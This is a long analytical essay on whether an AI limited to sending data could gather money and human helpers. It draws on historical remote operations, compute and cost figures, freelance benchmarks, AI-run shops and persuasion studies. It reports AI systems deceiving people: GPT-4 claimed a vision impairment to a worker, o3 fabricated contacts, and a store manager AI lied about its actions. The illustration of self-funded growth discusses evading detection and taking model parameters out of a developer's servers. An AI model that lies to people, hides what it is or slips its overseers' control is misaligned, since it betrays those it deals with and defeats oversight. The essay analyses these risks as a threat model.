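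In 2016 employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, posed on social media as American activists. They advertised rallies, asked real Americans to run them and sent money for props. For a rally in Florida they paid one person to build a cage on a truck and another to stand in it dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. In Houston they spent about $200 on advertising to organise two opposing demonstrations on the same day outside an Islamic centre.

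The agency's pages created 129 events on Facebook, and about 62,500 users said they would attend one, though far fewer may have come. Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report found that some rallies drew few people, if any, while others drew hundreds. Two employees had toured the United States in 2014 to gather information, but the agency didn't need its own people at the rallies, and the Americans who attended thought other Americans had invited them.

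In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023), Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times during the campaign and matched their answers to what had appeared in their Twitter feeds. They found no meaningful link between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in people's attitudes or votes. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and those most exposed were mainly committed Republicans.

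The study didn't cover Facebook or the emails that Russian military hackers stole from Democrats and leaked. A survey of that size also couldn't rule out a very small effect, which might matter in an election decided by about 80,000 votes in three states. Still, the operation's clearest achievements cost little, even though it had a budget of more than $1 million a month by late 2016, some of which paid for work aimed at other countries.

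US prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies in 2018. None of the 13 has stood trial, which shows one advantage of staying abroad.

### Arson by strangers

European governments expelled hundreds of Russian diplomats after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many of them suspected spies. Russia's intelligence services then turned increasingly to strangers hired online, often through the messaging app Telegram. The first jobs were sometimes as small as putting up leaflets or spraying graffiti. Recruits who did these could move on to filming railways or setting fires.

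The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press used a broader definition that included vandalism and cyberattacks, and had counted 145 incidents by the end of 2025. Online recruits did not carry out all of these. Police have caught many of those who took part, and Poland alone had detained 55 suspects by November 2025.

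Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer from the English Midlands, offered his services over Telegram to an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. In March 2024, men he had recruited set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. His contact complained that the men had acted too early and without approval. Police arrested Earl within a month, and a judge later sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

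Another recruit was a Ukrainian teenager who started a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said he did it for the promise of €10,000 and a BMW. He got more than three years in prison.

These fires show that a remote person can get a stranger to commit a serious crime for a modest sum. But the strangers were careless, and the people paying them could neither reliably control when they acted nor keep them out of jail. These problems hardly matter to a government that wants to cause alarm and can always recruit somebody else, but they would matter a great deal to anyone whose project needed the same people for several years. The fires also didn't stop European governments from arming Ukraine.

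### Bin Laden in Afghanistan and in hiding

Osama bin Laden tried working both in person and remotely. In Afghanistan he met and chose the leading September 11 hijackers himself. The attacks cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the US commission that investigated them, so money was not the main obstacle.

From about 2005, Osama bin Laden lived in a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without a telephone or internet connection. He saved letters on memory sticks, which couriers carried, and a reply could take weeks or months. US forces found his files when they killed him there in May 2011. In *Letters from Abbottabad* (2012), Nelly Lahoud and colleagues at West Point, the US military academy, analysed the first 17 documents that the US government released.

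Bin Laden spent much of his time as leader complaining. He thought that groups fighting in al-Qaeda's name were killing far too many Muslim civilians, but he couldn't make them stop. He wanted affiliates to get central approval for their public statements. He also asked for attacks on the aircraft of President Obama and General Petraeus, but none took place. He turned down a request for a formal merger from the Somali group al-Shabaab, but his successor announced one nine months after his death.

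Distance was only part of the reason for this. Al-Qaeda had also lost many experienced people to arrests and drone strikes, and the letters were slow because bin Laden feared that anything faster would reveal where he was. An AI with an internet connection could have sent the same orders in a second. But faster orders would not have given bin Laden a way to punish a commander who ignored them, and the affiliates had their own money and fighters.

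Even Osama bin Laden's secrecy depended on two brothers who lived in the compound and dealt with the outside world. By early 2011 they were exhausted and wanted to leave. The CIA had followed one of them, a courier, to the house.

### What it costs to check on people

A person who pays somebody far away to do a job usually can't see whether the work is getting done. How hard it is to check depends heavily on the job. A North Korean thief can watch the stolen cryptocurrency arrive, and Satoshi could run other programmers' code, but someone who pays for a wall to be built has no such easy check.

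A simple model shows what honesty costs. Suppose an intermediary cares only about money and could steal an amount G. Let p be the chance that the principal finds out, and V the value of the future work that the intermediary would then lose. Stealing doesn't pay as long as

p × V > G.

Suppose a site manager could pocket $10,000 meant for cement. If the owner sees only photographs and would catch the theft half the time, the manager is deterred only if getting caught would mean losing more than $20,000 in future earnings. Adding an independent inspector who also catches half of all thefts raises the chance of detection to 75% and lowers that threshold to about $13,300.

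The owner could also visit the site, which is the advantage a well-funded person has over one who works remotely. In a lawful building project, that advantage is worth roughly what an inspector charges, which is little compared with the price of a building. The inspector might take bribes, but the owner can hire a second one or sue.

Most of these remedies are unavailable when the work is criminal. The Russian recruiters offered little future work, so V was close to zero, and every inspector would have been another witness. Cheated criminals can't go to court either. North Korean workers have threatened violence to get paid after companies discovered them, which suggests that they had few better options.

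More helpers also make a secret harder to keep. If each of six people has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a scheme in a given year, and the risks are independent, the scheme has a 53% chance of staying secret for one year and a 15% chance of staying secret for three. Paying people more may keep them quiet for a while, but it can't stop them from making mistakes or protect them from a police search.

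In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish traders from North Africa did business around the Mediterranean largely by letter. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that they kept their overseas representatives honest by sharing news of anyone who cheated, because the whole group would then refuse to employ that person. Other historians think courts mattered more. Either way, the traders could rely on a community or a legal system, and a newcomer with only money would have found it harder to get the same service.

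### Famous successes are a biased sample

Satoshi is famous because Bitcoin worked. Earlier designs for digital money, such as Wei Dai's b-money and Nick Szabo's bit gold, came from capable people on the same mailing lists but never became working currencies. Since then people have launched millions of other coins over the internet, and most are now worthless. Someone who looked only at Bitcoin would greatly overestimate what a clever stranger can achieve with a paper and some code.

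Most of the other successes also came from organisations. The PCC's leaders had known many of their followers in person, and North Korea's hackers have a state's support. Neither case shows what a lone remote adult with $10 million could do in a country where they knew nobody. The Russian rallies are closer to that situation because the organisers had no trusted people at the events, but the organisers mostly asked Americans to do something legal for an afternoon.

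The sample is also biased in the other direction. These cases are well documented largely because police, prosecutors and soldiers investigated them, so nearly all involve secrecy and an enemy who wanted to stop the work. Investors who buy flats in cities they have never visited, or have goods made by factories they know only through email, are rarely investigated. They can use contracts, letting agents and inspectors, and if a tenant stops paying, they can hire a lawyer by email.

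## How much labour and money could a data-only AI command?

A data-only AI ordinarily starts with no savings, unlike a landlord who manages flats by email. But it may have plenty of labour, because each of its copies can do paid work. Whether the copies could make it rich depends on how many can run, what they cost and what clients will pay for their work.

### From 300 million copies to 90

Karnofsky's estimate in the Cold Takes post compares two amounts of computing. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives

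10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or a little over 300 million years of work by a single copy. If the training took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies side by side for the next year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky adapted both numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra. His training figure is ten times the computing power she expected to be available in 2036, and about three million times what GPT-3's training needed. His running figure, 10¹⁴ operations a second, looks more reasonable. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter (a number it learned in training) for every token, or piece of a word, that it writes. At that speed, a model using a trillion parameters could write 50 tokens a second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

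In his Nintil essay, Ricón objects that memory limits how many copies of an AI can run at once. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 GB. He assumed that it was trained on 1,024 processors with 32 GB each, and their combined 32,768 GB would hold about 90 sets of parameters. If computing speed were the only limit, the same processors could have run something like 100,000 copies.

### How one loaded model does many jobs at once

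Many copies of an AI can share one set of parameters, although Ricón's figure of 90 assumes that each copy needs its own. To write a token, a processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore group conversations into batches, and the processor fetches each parameter once to produce the next token in every conversation in the batch. The AI might design a bracket in one conversation while answering a customer's email in another. For paid work, each conversation counts as a separate copy.

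Memory also limits batching, because the processors must store intermediate results for the text of each conversation. GPT-3 needed about 4.7 MB per token for these results, or nearly 10 GB for a conversation of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens. If Ricón's processors had held one set of parameters and used all their remaining memory for these results, they could have handled about 3,400 full-length conversations at once. That is nearly 40 times Ricón's figure but far below 100,000.

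Newer equipment makes memory less of a problem. The H100, a processor that Nvidia launched in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and has 80 GB of memory. At Karnofsky's rate, each H100 could do the arithmetic for ten copies. A group of 64 would have 5,120 GB in total, so a 1,000 GB model would leave about 6.4 GB for each of 640 conversations. This is tight, but recent models store their notes far more compactly than GPT-3 did.

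Memory might therefore cut Karnofsky's estimate severalfold, but not from hundreds of millions to hundreds. A bigger doubt is whether an AI would ever get access to the machines, since his estimate implies about 30 million H100s running for a year.

The largest groups of agents that developers have described are much smaller. CNN reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had used about 950 Claude agents to search DNA databases for 21 hours. That is about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that about 1,000 agents took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. A well-funded person could hardly recruit and brief a thousand specialists for one day's work. But Anthropic chose both tasks and supplied the computers.

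### What an hour of AI work costs

Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much. An agent also has to reread its earlier work at every step, and for this Anthropic charges a discounted $0.20 per million tokens on both models (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

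The table shows the estimated cost of an hour's continuous work if both models write at Opus 5's speed, about 190,000 tokens an hour. The estimates also assume that the agent takes 200 steps an hour and rereads 100,000 tokens at each one.

| Cost per hour | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 190,000 tokens | $7.60 | $3.80 |
| Rereading 20 million stored tokens | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Storing 400,000 new tokens | $4.00 | $2.00 |
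| Total | $15.60 | $9.80 |

An agent that reads less would cost less, and the early reviewer who put GPT-6 Astra at under $6 an hour may have given it lighter work. Weaker models are even cheaper. Forkast reported that in mid-2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Flash cost $0.28 per million tokens written, which is about five cents an hour at the same speed.

The Remote Labor Index records what clients paid human professionals for its projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects that took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about $23 an hour. Typical projects are smaller and pay less per hour. Scale AI, which helped create the index, gives medians of 11.5 hours and $200 per project, or about $17 an hour.

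By these figures, an hour of the best AI costs slightly less than an hour of a freelancer's time. But the AI may do far more in that hour, or may produce work that no client would accept, so the cost of a finished job is a better guide. Franzen reports that on a test of whether a software change is good enough for a real project, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at one of its middle settings. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same but cost $12.82, despite its lower prices. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 and scored worse than it did at a cheaper setting.

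### How well AIs earn money

According to figures from Anthropic that Hinchcliffe cites, Fable 5.2 had raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index from Fable 5's 15.8% to 41.3% by November 2026. In the same figures, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

That rise may be enough to turn a loss into a profit. The average project on the index was worth about $583, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each one. If clients paid only for work as good as a professional's, Fable 5 would earn about $92 per attempt and Fable 5.2 about $241. An AI that spent the full $150 every time would break even at a success rate of about 26%.

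This calculation assumes that the AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety found some support for that, since earlier models' success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer. But a few large projects raise the average payment. If every project paid the median of $200, Fable 5.2 would earn only $83 per attempt.

The AI would also have trouble telling which of its work was good enough to send. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built from a leading model passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges passed 6.3%. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 faked an attractive picture with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

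Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in the index are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they really want and chase late payments.

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, covers more of that work. The AI runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as an average over five runs. The AI starts with $500, pays $2 a day in rent and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It also pays $100 for every million tokens it writes, which comes to $6,000 to $10,000 for the year at 60 to 100 million tokens a run. Real customers of Opus 5.5 would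 pay a fifth of that for the same number of tokens.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version of the test with three competing AIs. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the ordinary version, where the machine has no AI competitors. Even that would be a modest income for a person, but an AI might run a thousand such businesses at once, which one person couldn't do.

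Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a harder test in 2023. He would give an AI $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million within a few months by selling products online. The AI would have to spot a trend, design a product, find a manufacturer and write the advertising. People could help with legal steps such as opening a bank account. Success would be impressive, but we would learn little from a failure, because hardly any human traders multiply their money by ten in a few months. Fable 5.2 doubted that its newsletter business would reach even Mollick's much lower target.

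Truth Terminal is the best-known example of an AI that acquired a fortune. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand researcher, created it as an experiment and let it post strange jokes and prophecies on social media in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, a stranger launched a cryptocurrency based on one of its running jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and within weeks its total supply was worth about $1 billion on paper. Admirers had sent some of the coins to a digital wallet associated with the AI, which made it a millionaire. The coin later lost most of its value.

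Truth Terminal shows that people will give money to an AI that entertains them, even when they know it is an AI. But its fortune came from a gift and a craze, and much of its appeal was its novelty. Ayrey also looked after the wallet, so the AI couldn't spend the money without him.

### An illustration: an AI that pays for its own servers

Karnofsky expects AIs to use their earnings to rent more computers, run more copies of themselves and earn still more. He notes that an AI could pose as an ordinary customer, because renting server time from Amazon doesn't require showing up in person.

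Suppose that one copy attempts 20 freelance projects a month at a cost of $150 each, or $3,000 in total. It succeeds as often as Fable 5.2 does on the Remote Labor Index and gets the average payment, so it earns about $4,800. It keeps everything and spends all of it on running more copies the following month. If r is the monthly income per copy and c the monthly cost, the number of copies after t months is

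(r ÷ c)ᵗ = 1.6ᵗ.

The AI would have about 280 copies after a year. After a little over 17 months it would have $10 million, as much as the well-funded person. These figures are not a forecast. They rest on invented conditions that favour the AI, including that every copy always has a client waiting and that no client minds most of the work failing.

Demand would probably run out before the AI reached $10 million. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the website Upwork from 2021 to early 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Those freelancers completed about 2.26 million contracts, or 36,000 a month. By month 16, the AI's copies would be attempting more projects each month than all the freelancers together completed.

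Siddiq and Zhang found that demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Qualifications, work history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This might help an AI with no work history, but the greater importance of price makes it harder to charge much more than cost. In the illustration, a 38% fall in prices would wipe out the profit.

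The AI would also have to pay people to open accounts and receive money for it. If they took 14% of its income, as the American helpers in the North Korean job scheme did, it would have 46 copies after a year instead of 280. Each new account might also need another willing person or stolen identity, and adding people is harder than adding servers.

A freelance website might also notice hundreds of accounts writing in the same style, or close accounts after too many complaints. If the copies of the AI run on a developer's servers, the developer can read their work and cut them off. An AI could avoid this by renting bare servers, but it would first have to get its parameters out of the developer's computers. The table adds these obstacles one at a time.

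| Conditions | Monthly growth | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited clients and no obstacles | 60% | 280 |
| Helpers take 14% of income | 38% | 46 |
| Websites also close 20% of accounts each month | 10% | 3 |
| Prices also fall by 10% | −1% | Just under 1 |

So fairly ordinary obstacles are enough to stop the growth. But growth would be rapid again, even with all the obstacles in the table, if the AI's success rate rose from 41% to 80% or its costs halved. Success rates have been rising and prices have been falling. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the version before it.

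In the table, detection causes a steady loss of accounts, but one investigation could expose the whole operation. If the chance of that were 10% each month, the AI would have about a 17% chance of lasting the 17 months it needs to reach $10 million. A legal business with an approving owner would avoid this risk, but the owner would normally keep the profits.

### Are the profits already taken?

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and political blogger, argues that extra intelligence brings less and less benefit. A person understands addition much better than a cat does, he says, but a superintelligence would not understand it much better than a person. The most useful patterns tend to be the simplest, so people have already found most of them. Ricón largely agrees, and applies the argument to financial markets in the Nintil essay. A brilliant trading firm might make 40% a year, but only on a relatively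 small fund, such as Medallion, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies. As a fund grows, its own trades move prices against it, and rivals copy what works.

A cap like this is a good objection to stories in which an AI buys up the world economy, but it does little to weaken the claim that an AI could match a well-funded person. A fund that is small by Wall Street's standards can still hold billions of dollars, so an AI could reach $10 million long before it hit the cap.

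The growth rate is more of a problem. At 40% a year, $100,000 takes almost seven years to become $1 million and nearly 14 to become $10 million. The AI would also have to find profitable trades that existing firms have missed, although those firms have excellent data, computers beside the exchanges and their own AI models.

In reply to arguments like Yarvin's, the writer Gwern Branwen says that small advantages can matter enormously in a competition. His example, in a passage Ricón quotes, is an investor who beats the market by 1% each year, which can be worth a billionaire's fortune. But that takes a great deal of capital. On $10 million, an extra 1% is $100,000 a year, or the salary of one employee.

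Yarvin tests his argument by imagining a villain who gets advice from a superintelligence. Ricón answers that an AI acting for itself would do better than a person following its advice, because it could act at once and would have no colleagues to coordinate. This would help in a business that depends on quick replies or on handling thousands of small orders, but would help less in share trading, where computers already make many of the decisions. Ricón also expects a hostile AI to start with ransom demands and stolen cryptocurrency, but it would lack the state protection that North Korea's hackers have.

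Earning money honestly would be difficult for the AI because everyone else can rent the same AI. At $15.60 an hour each, a person or an AI with $10 million could run about 73 agents day and night for a year. A human freelancer who uses Fable 5.2 pays the same price per token, can check the work before the client sees it, and already has a bank account. Competition between such freelancers would push prices down towards the cost of the tokens plus a wage for the checking.

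A model that the public can't use would be in a stronger position if no rival could match its work, because it could charge well above its costs until somebody released a model as good. But only its developer would have the model, so the AI would need the developer's permission to sell its work or a way to sell it unnoticed.

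## Will people do physical work for an AI?

Even with money, an AI that can only send data needs people to do physical work for it. It can pay them or persuade them to help for some other reason. People who work for pay would usually do the same job for any client, so the AI needs little more than to offer fair pay and clear instructions. Volunteers, however, have to care about the client or the cause.

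A well-known example of paid work for an AI comes from OpenAI's March 2023 description of GPT-4. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. ARC Evals, which ran the test, later explained in *The TaskRabbit example* that its staff had helped the agent when it got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because they wanted to see what slightly better models might do. The worker did a small job for an AI without knowing it, but GPT-4 might not have managed to arrange the job alone.

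### A website where software can hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, makes it much easier for an AI agent to hire people for physical work. An agent can connect to the site directly, search for people by place and skill, and post a job with a price and the proof required, such as a photograph. A third party then holds the client's money until the client approves the proof. By December 2026, RentAHuman had more than 787,000 profiles, which listed over 100 countries between them.

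The marketplace has far more workers than jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February. Many were open to several workers, so there were 12,049 places in total, and workers had filled fewer than 3% of them. The median job paid $25 per person. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid.

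The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) reports that other users have complained of getting hardly any offers or struggling to collect their pay.

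People do complete some of the jobs. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) describes an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to see how the website worked and hired someone to stand in central Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The person earned $70. In Porto, someone earned €9 (€54 an hour) by walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The client never explained why they wanted this done.

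It is hard to tell how many of the clients are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 jobs had arrived through connections meant for software. But the website labelled the client as human in 300 of the jobs, including all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 jobs from the end of May, of which 676 were labelled as human and 72 as agent or bot. If the labels were as unreliable in May as in February, software posted more than 72 of those jobs.

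Jobs that software posts may still be a person's idea. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also notes that the agent usually works for a company or developer. A few of the February jobs look more independent of human direction. An agent called Clawdia posted a job for someone to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another automated system offered to pay people to phone a public library and send what they learned to a web address that fed straight into its software.

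In May, about three quarters of the jobs with an agent or bot label required physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label. This difference is expected because AI clients can't do physical work themselves, but the 72 jobs with an agent or bot label came from only 20 named clients, so one or two projects could account for much of the difference.

RentAHuman is much better evidence that people are willing to work for AIs than that AIs have much work for them. At $25 a job, a well-funded person's $10 million would pay for 400,000 jobs, so price is hardly an obstacle. But more than half of the jobs in YeckehZaare's sample had already been cancelled, and two smaller rivals had almost no jobs.

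### Shops with an AI manager

A shop is a harder test than an errand because the same people have to turn up every week. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated vending machine, opened a real shop in San Francisco in spring 2026 and made an AI called Luna its manager. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews with the camera off and hired two full-time workers. According to Moneywise, one of them, Felix Johnson, had been wary because of AI recruitment scams, but the interview impressed him.

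Humans did the things that required a legal person. Andon Labs' two founders signed the lease, one of them said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Johnson therefore had a company to sue if he wasn't paid, which an AI acting alone could not have offered him.

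Luna was better at hiring people than at managing them. It muddled the staff's schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna lied about what it had done in the store, monitored its staff and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that somebody first had to remind Luna of a policy it had written.

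Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, with $21,000 and an AI manager called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. It screened job applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. Baristas serve the customers and get their instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging app.

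By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it did not order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory, since it lost track of what it had already ordered. The company hoped that the early losses were mostly set-up costs, but six months later most days brought fewer than ten purchases. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the café's revenue was no more than the cost of running Mona.

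The San Francisco shop was also losing money fast in September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An earlier AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office had bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. The problems in all three businesses were commercial. The staff of the shop and the café did what the AI asked, apart from one who was usually late. However, they knew that a real company backed the experiment, so we can't tell how many would have stayed if the AI had been their only employer.

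### Why a plumber rarely asks who the client is

A plumber who gets an email about a leaking pipe wants an address, a deposit and someone to open the door. The deposit offers protection against a dishonest client, so the plumber has little reason to find out more about who sent the email. Escrow offers similar protection to strangers who do business online.

Many human clients also stay hidden. In the 1960s the Walt Disney Company bought some 27,000 acres in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names, so that landowners would not raise their prices. English and American law generally allows someone acting for another to make a binding contract without revealing whom they represent. But a court can normally reach the person or company they represent. When the client is an AI, the worker has a contract with whoever is behind the account, or possibly with nobody.

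Some transactions require the client to prove who they are. Others require a licence, which is easier for an AI to deal with because the worker usually holds it.

| What the AI wants | What the other side usually requires | Can the AI get it with money alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A parcel delivered or a building photographed | Payment, or money in escrow | Yes |
| A shop rewired | A qualified electrician | Yes, if the owner of the building agrees |
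| A lease on the shop | A tenant who can sign and whom the landlord can sue | No, it needs a person or company |
| Permanent staff | An employer registered with the tax authority | No, it needs a person or company |
| A bank account | Identity documents, and often a live image of a face | No, it needs a real person |

An AI can try to hire someone to provide the face or address it lacks. One of the February jobs on RentAHuman offered $60 an hour for posing as another person in job interviews and daily team calls. The North Korean job schemes showed that people will rent out their faces and addresses.

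Whoever signs for the AI also gets legal control, which puts the AI's property at risk. A dishonest site manager can steal the money for the cement, but a helper who owns the company on paper can keep the whole shop. If the AI puts all its property in one helper's name, G, the possible theft in the earlier model, is as large as it can be, and the AI can't go to court to get the property back. A remote person could at least sign the lease electronically in their own name.

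### Twenty-five people in a park

Money played little part in a real event that AI agents organised in 2025. The AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, work together on a goal. Starting in May 2025, their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. After 33 days, about 25 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for a live performance of an interactive science-fiction story, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025).

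The agents needed a lot of human help. OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to find a venue, made up a budget, a phone and a list of contacts, and the other agents saved these in their notes as facts. By day 20, the human staff had told the agents to give up on a venue and pick a park, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Another agent then made a sign-up form and began advertising on social media, while o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people.

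Most of these mistakes reflect the limits of a 2025 model, and AI Digest suspected at the time that one of the Claude models would have done better at finding the venue. The attendance is harder to interpret, since some people probably came because AIs had organised the event, just as Truth Terminal's admirers gave it coins partly because it was an AI. That attraction will fade as such events become common, and an AI that had to hide what it was could not use it.

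### Persuading people in conversation

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on far larger groups, mostly by measuring opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models and then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that no AI had tried to persuade.

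A conversation with a strong model was 40% to 50% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more effective, and a good prompt made it as much as 27% more effective. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. When the researchers combined everything that helped, the models moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These models persuaded people by filling their replies with factual claims, almost a third of which were inaccurate.

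Effects are usually smaller when people already have firm views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the AI's candidate moved by about 10 points.

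The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect earlier researchers measured for political advertisements. But someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to talk with the AI, whereas outside a study an AI would first have to get a stranger to reply.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues gave 1,242 Americans an online quiz. Some answered alone, while others chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz-takers also earned more for correct answers, so giving in to a false argument cost them money.

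Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was pushing 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was largest, at about 10 percentage points, when it argued for wrong answers. Its lead shrank as the quiz went on, which suggests that an AI might struggle to keep somebody's trust for months. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public rather than salespeople or con artists, so beating them doesn't show superhuman persuasion. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and a current model might well do better.

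### From opinions to actions

Getting people to act is harder than getting them to change an answer on a quiz or survey, which takes almost no effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI could lead people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. Its two experiments involved more than 14,000 people, and in one result the share who signed a petition rose by 19.7 percentage points. This is a large effect on a real action, but signing a petition is easy and legal.

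The same experiments found no link between how much an AI changed people's opinions and how much it changed their behaviour. Giving people more information helped change their minds but did not make them noticeably more likely to act. So the opinion experiments may lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much practical help an AI could get.

People can also be less willing to help when they know they are talking to software. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi and colleagues, 2020), a chatbot asked 790 people to donate to charity, and those who believed it was human were more likely to give. The chatbot was primitive by today's standards, but the finding suggests that disclosing that it is software reduces an AI's chance of getting help more when it asks for a favour than when it offers $25.

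*Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, came closer to measuring trust. Participants spent a week texting with partners they believed were human, though some were AI agents. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% of those texting with an AI did so, compared with 18% of those texting with a human. The experiment was too small to give a precise figure, and installing an app takes only a minute. But the AI had won the trust of people it hadn't known before, using only text, over several days.

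### Attachment to chatbots

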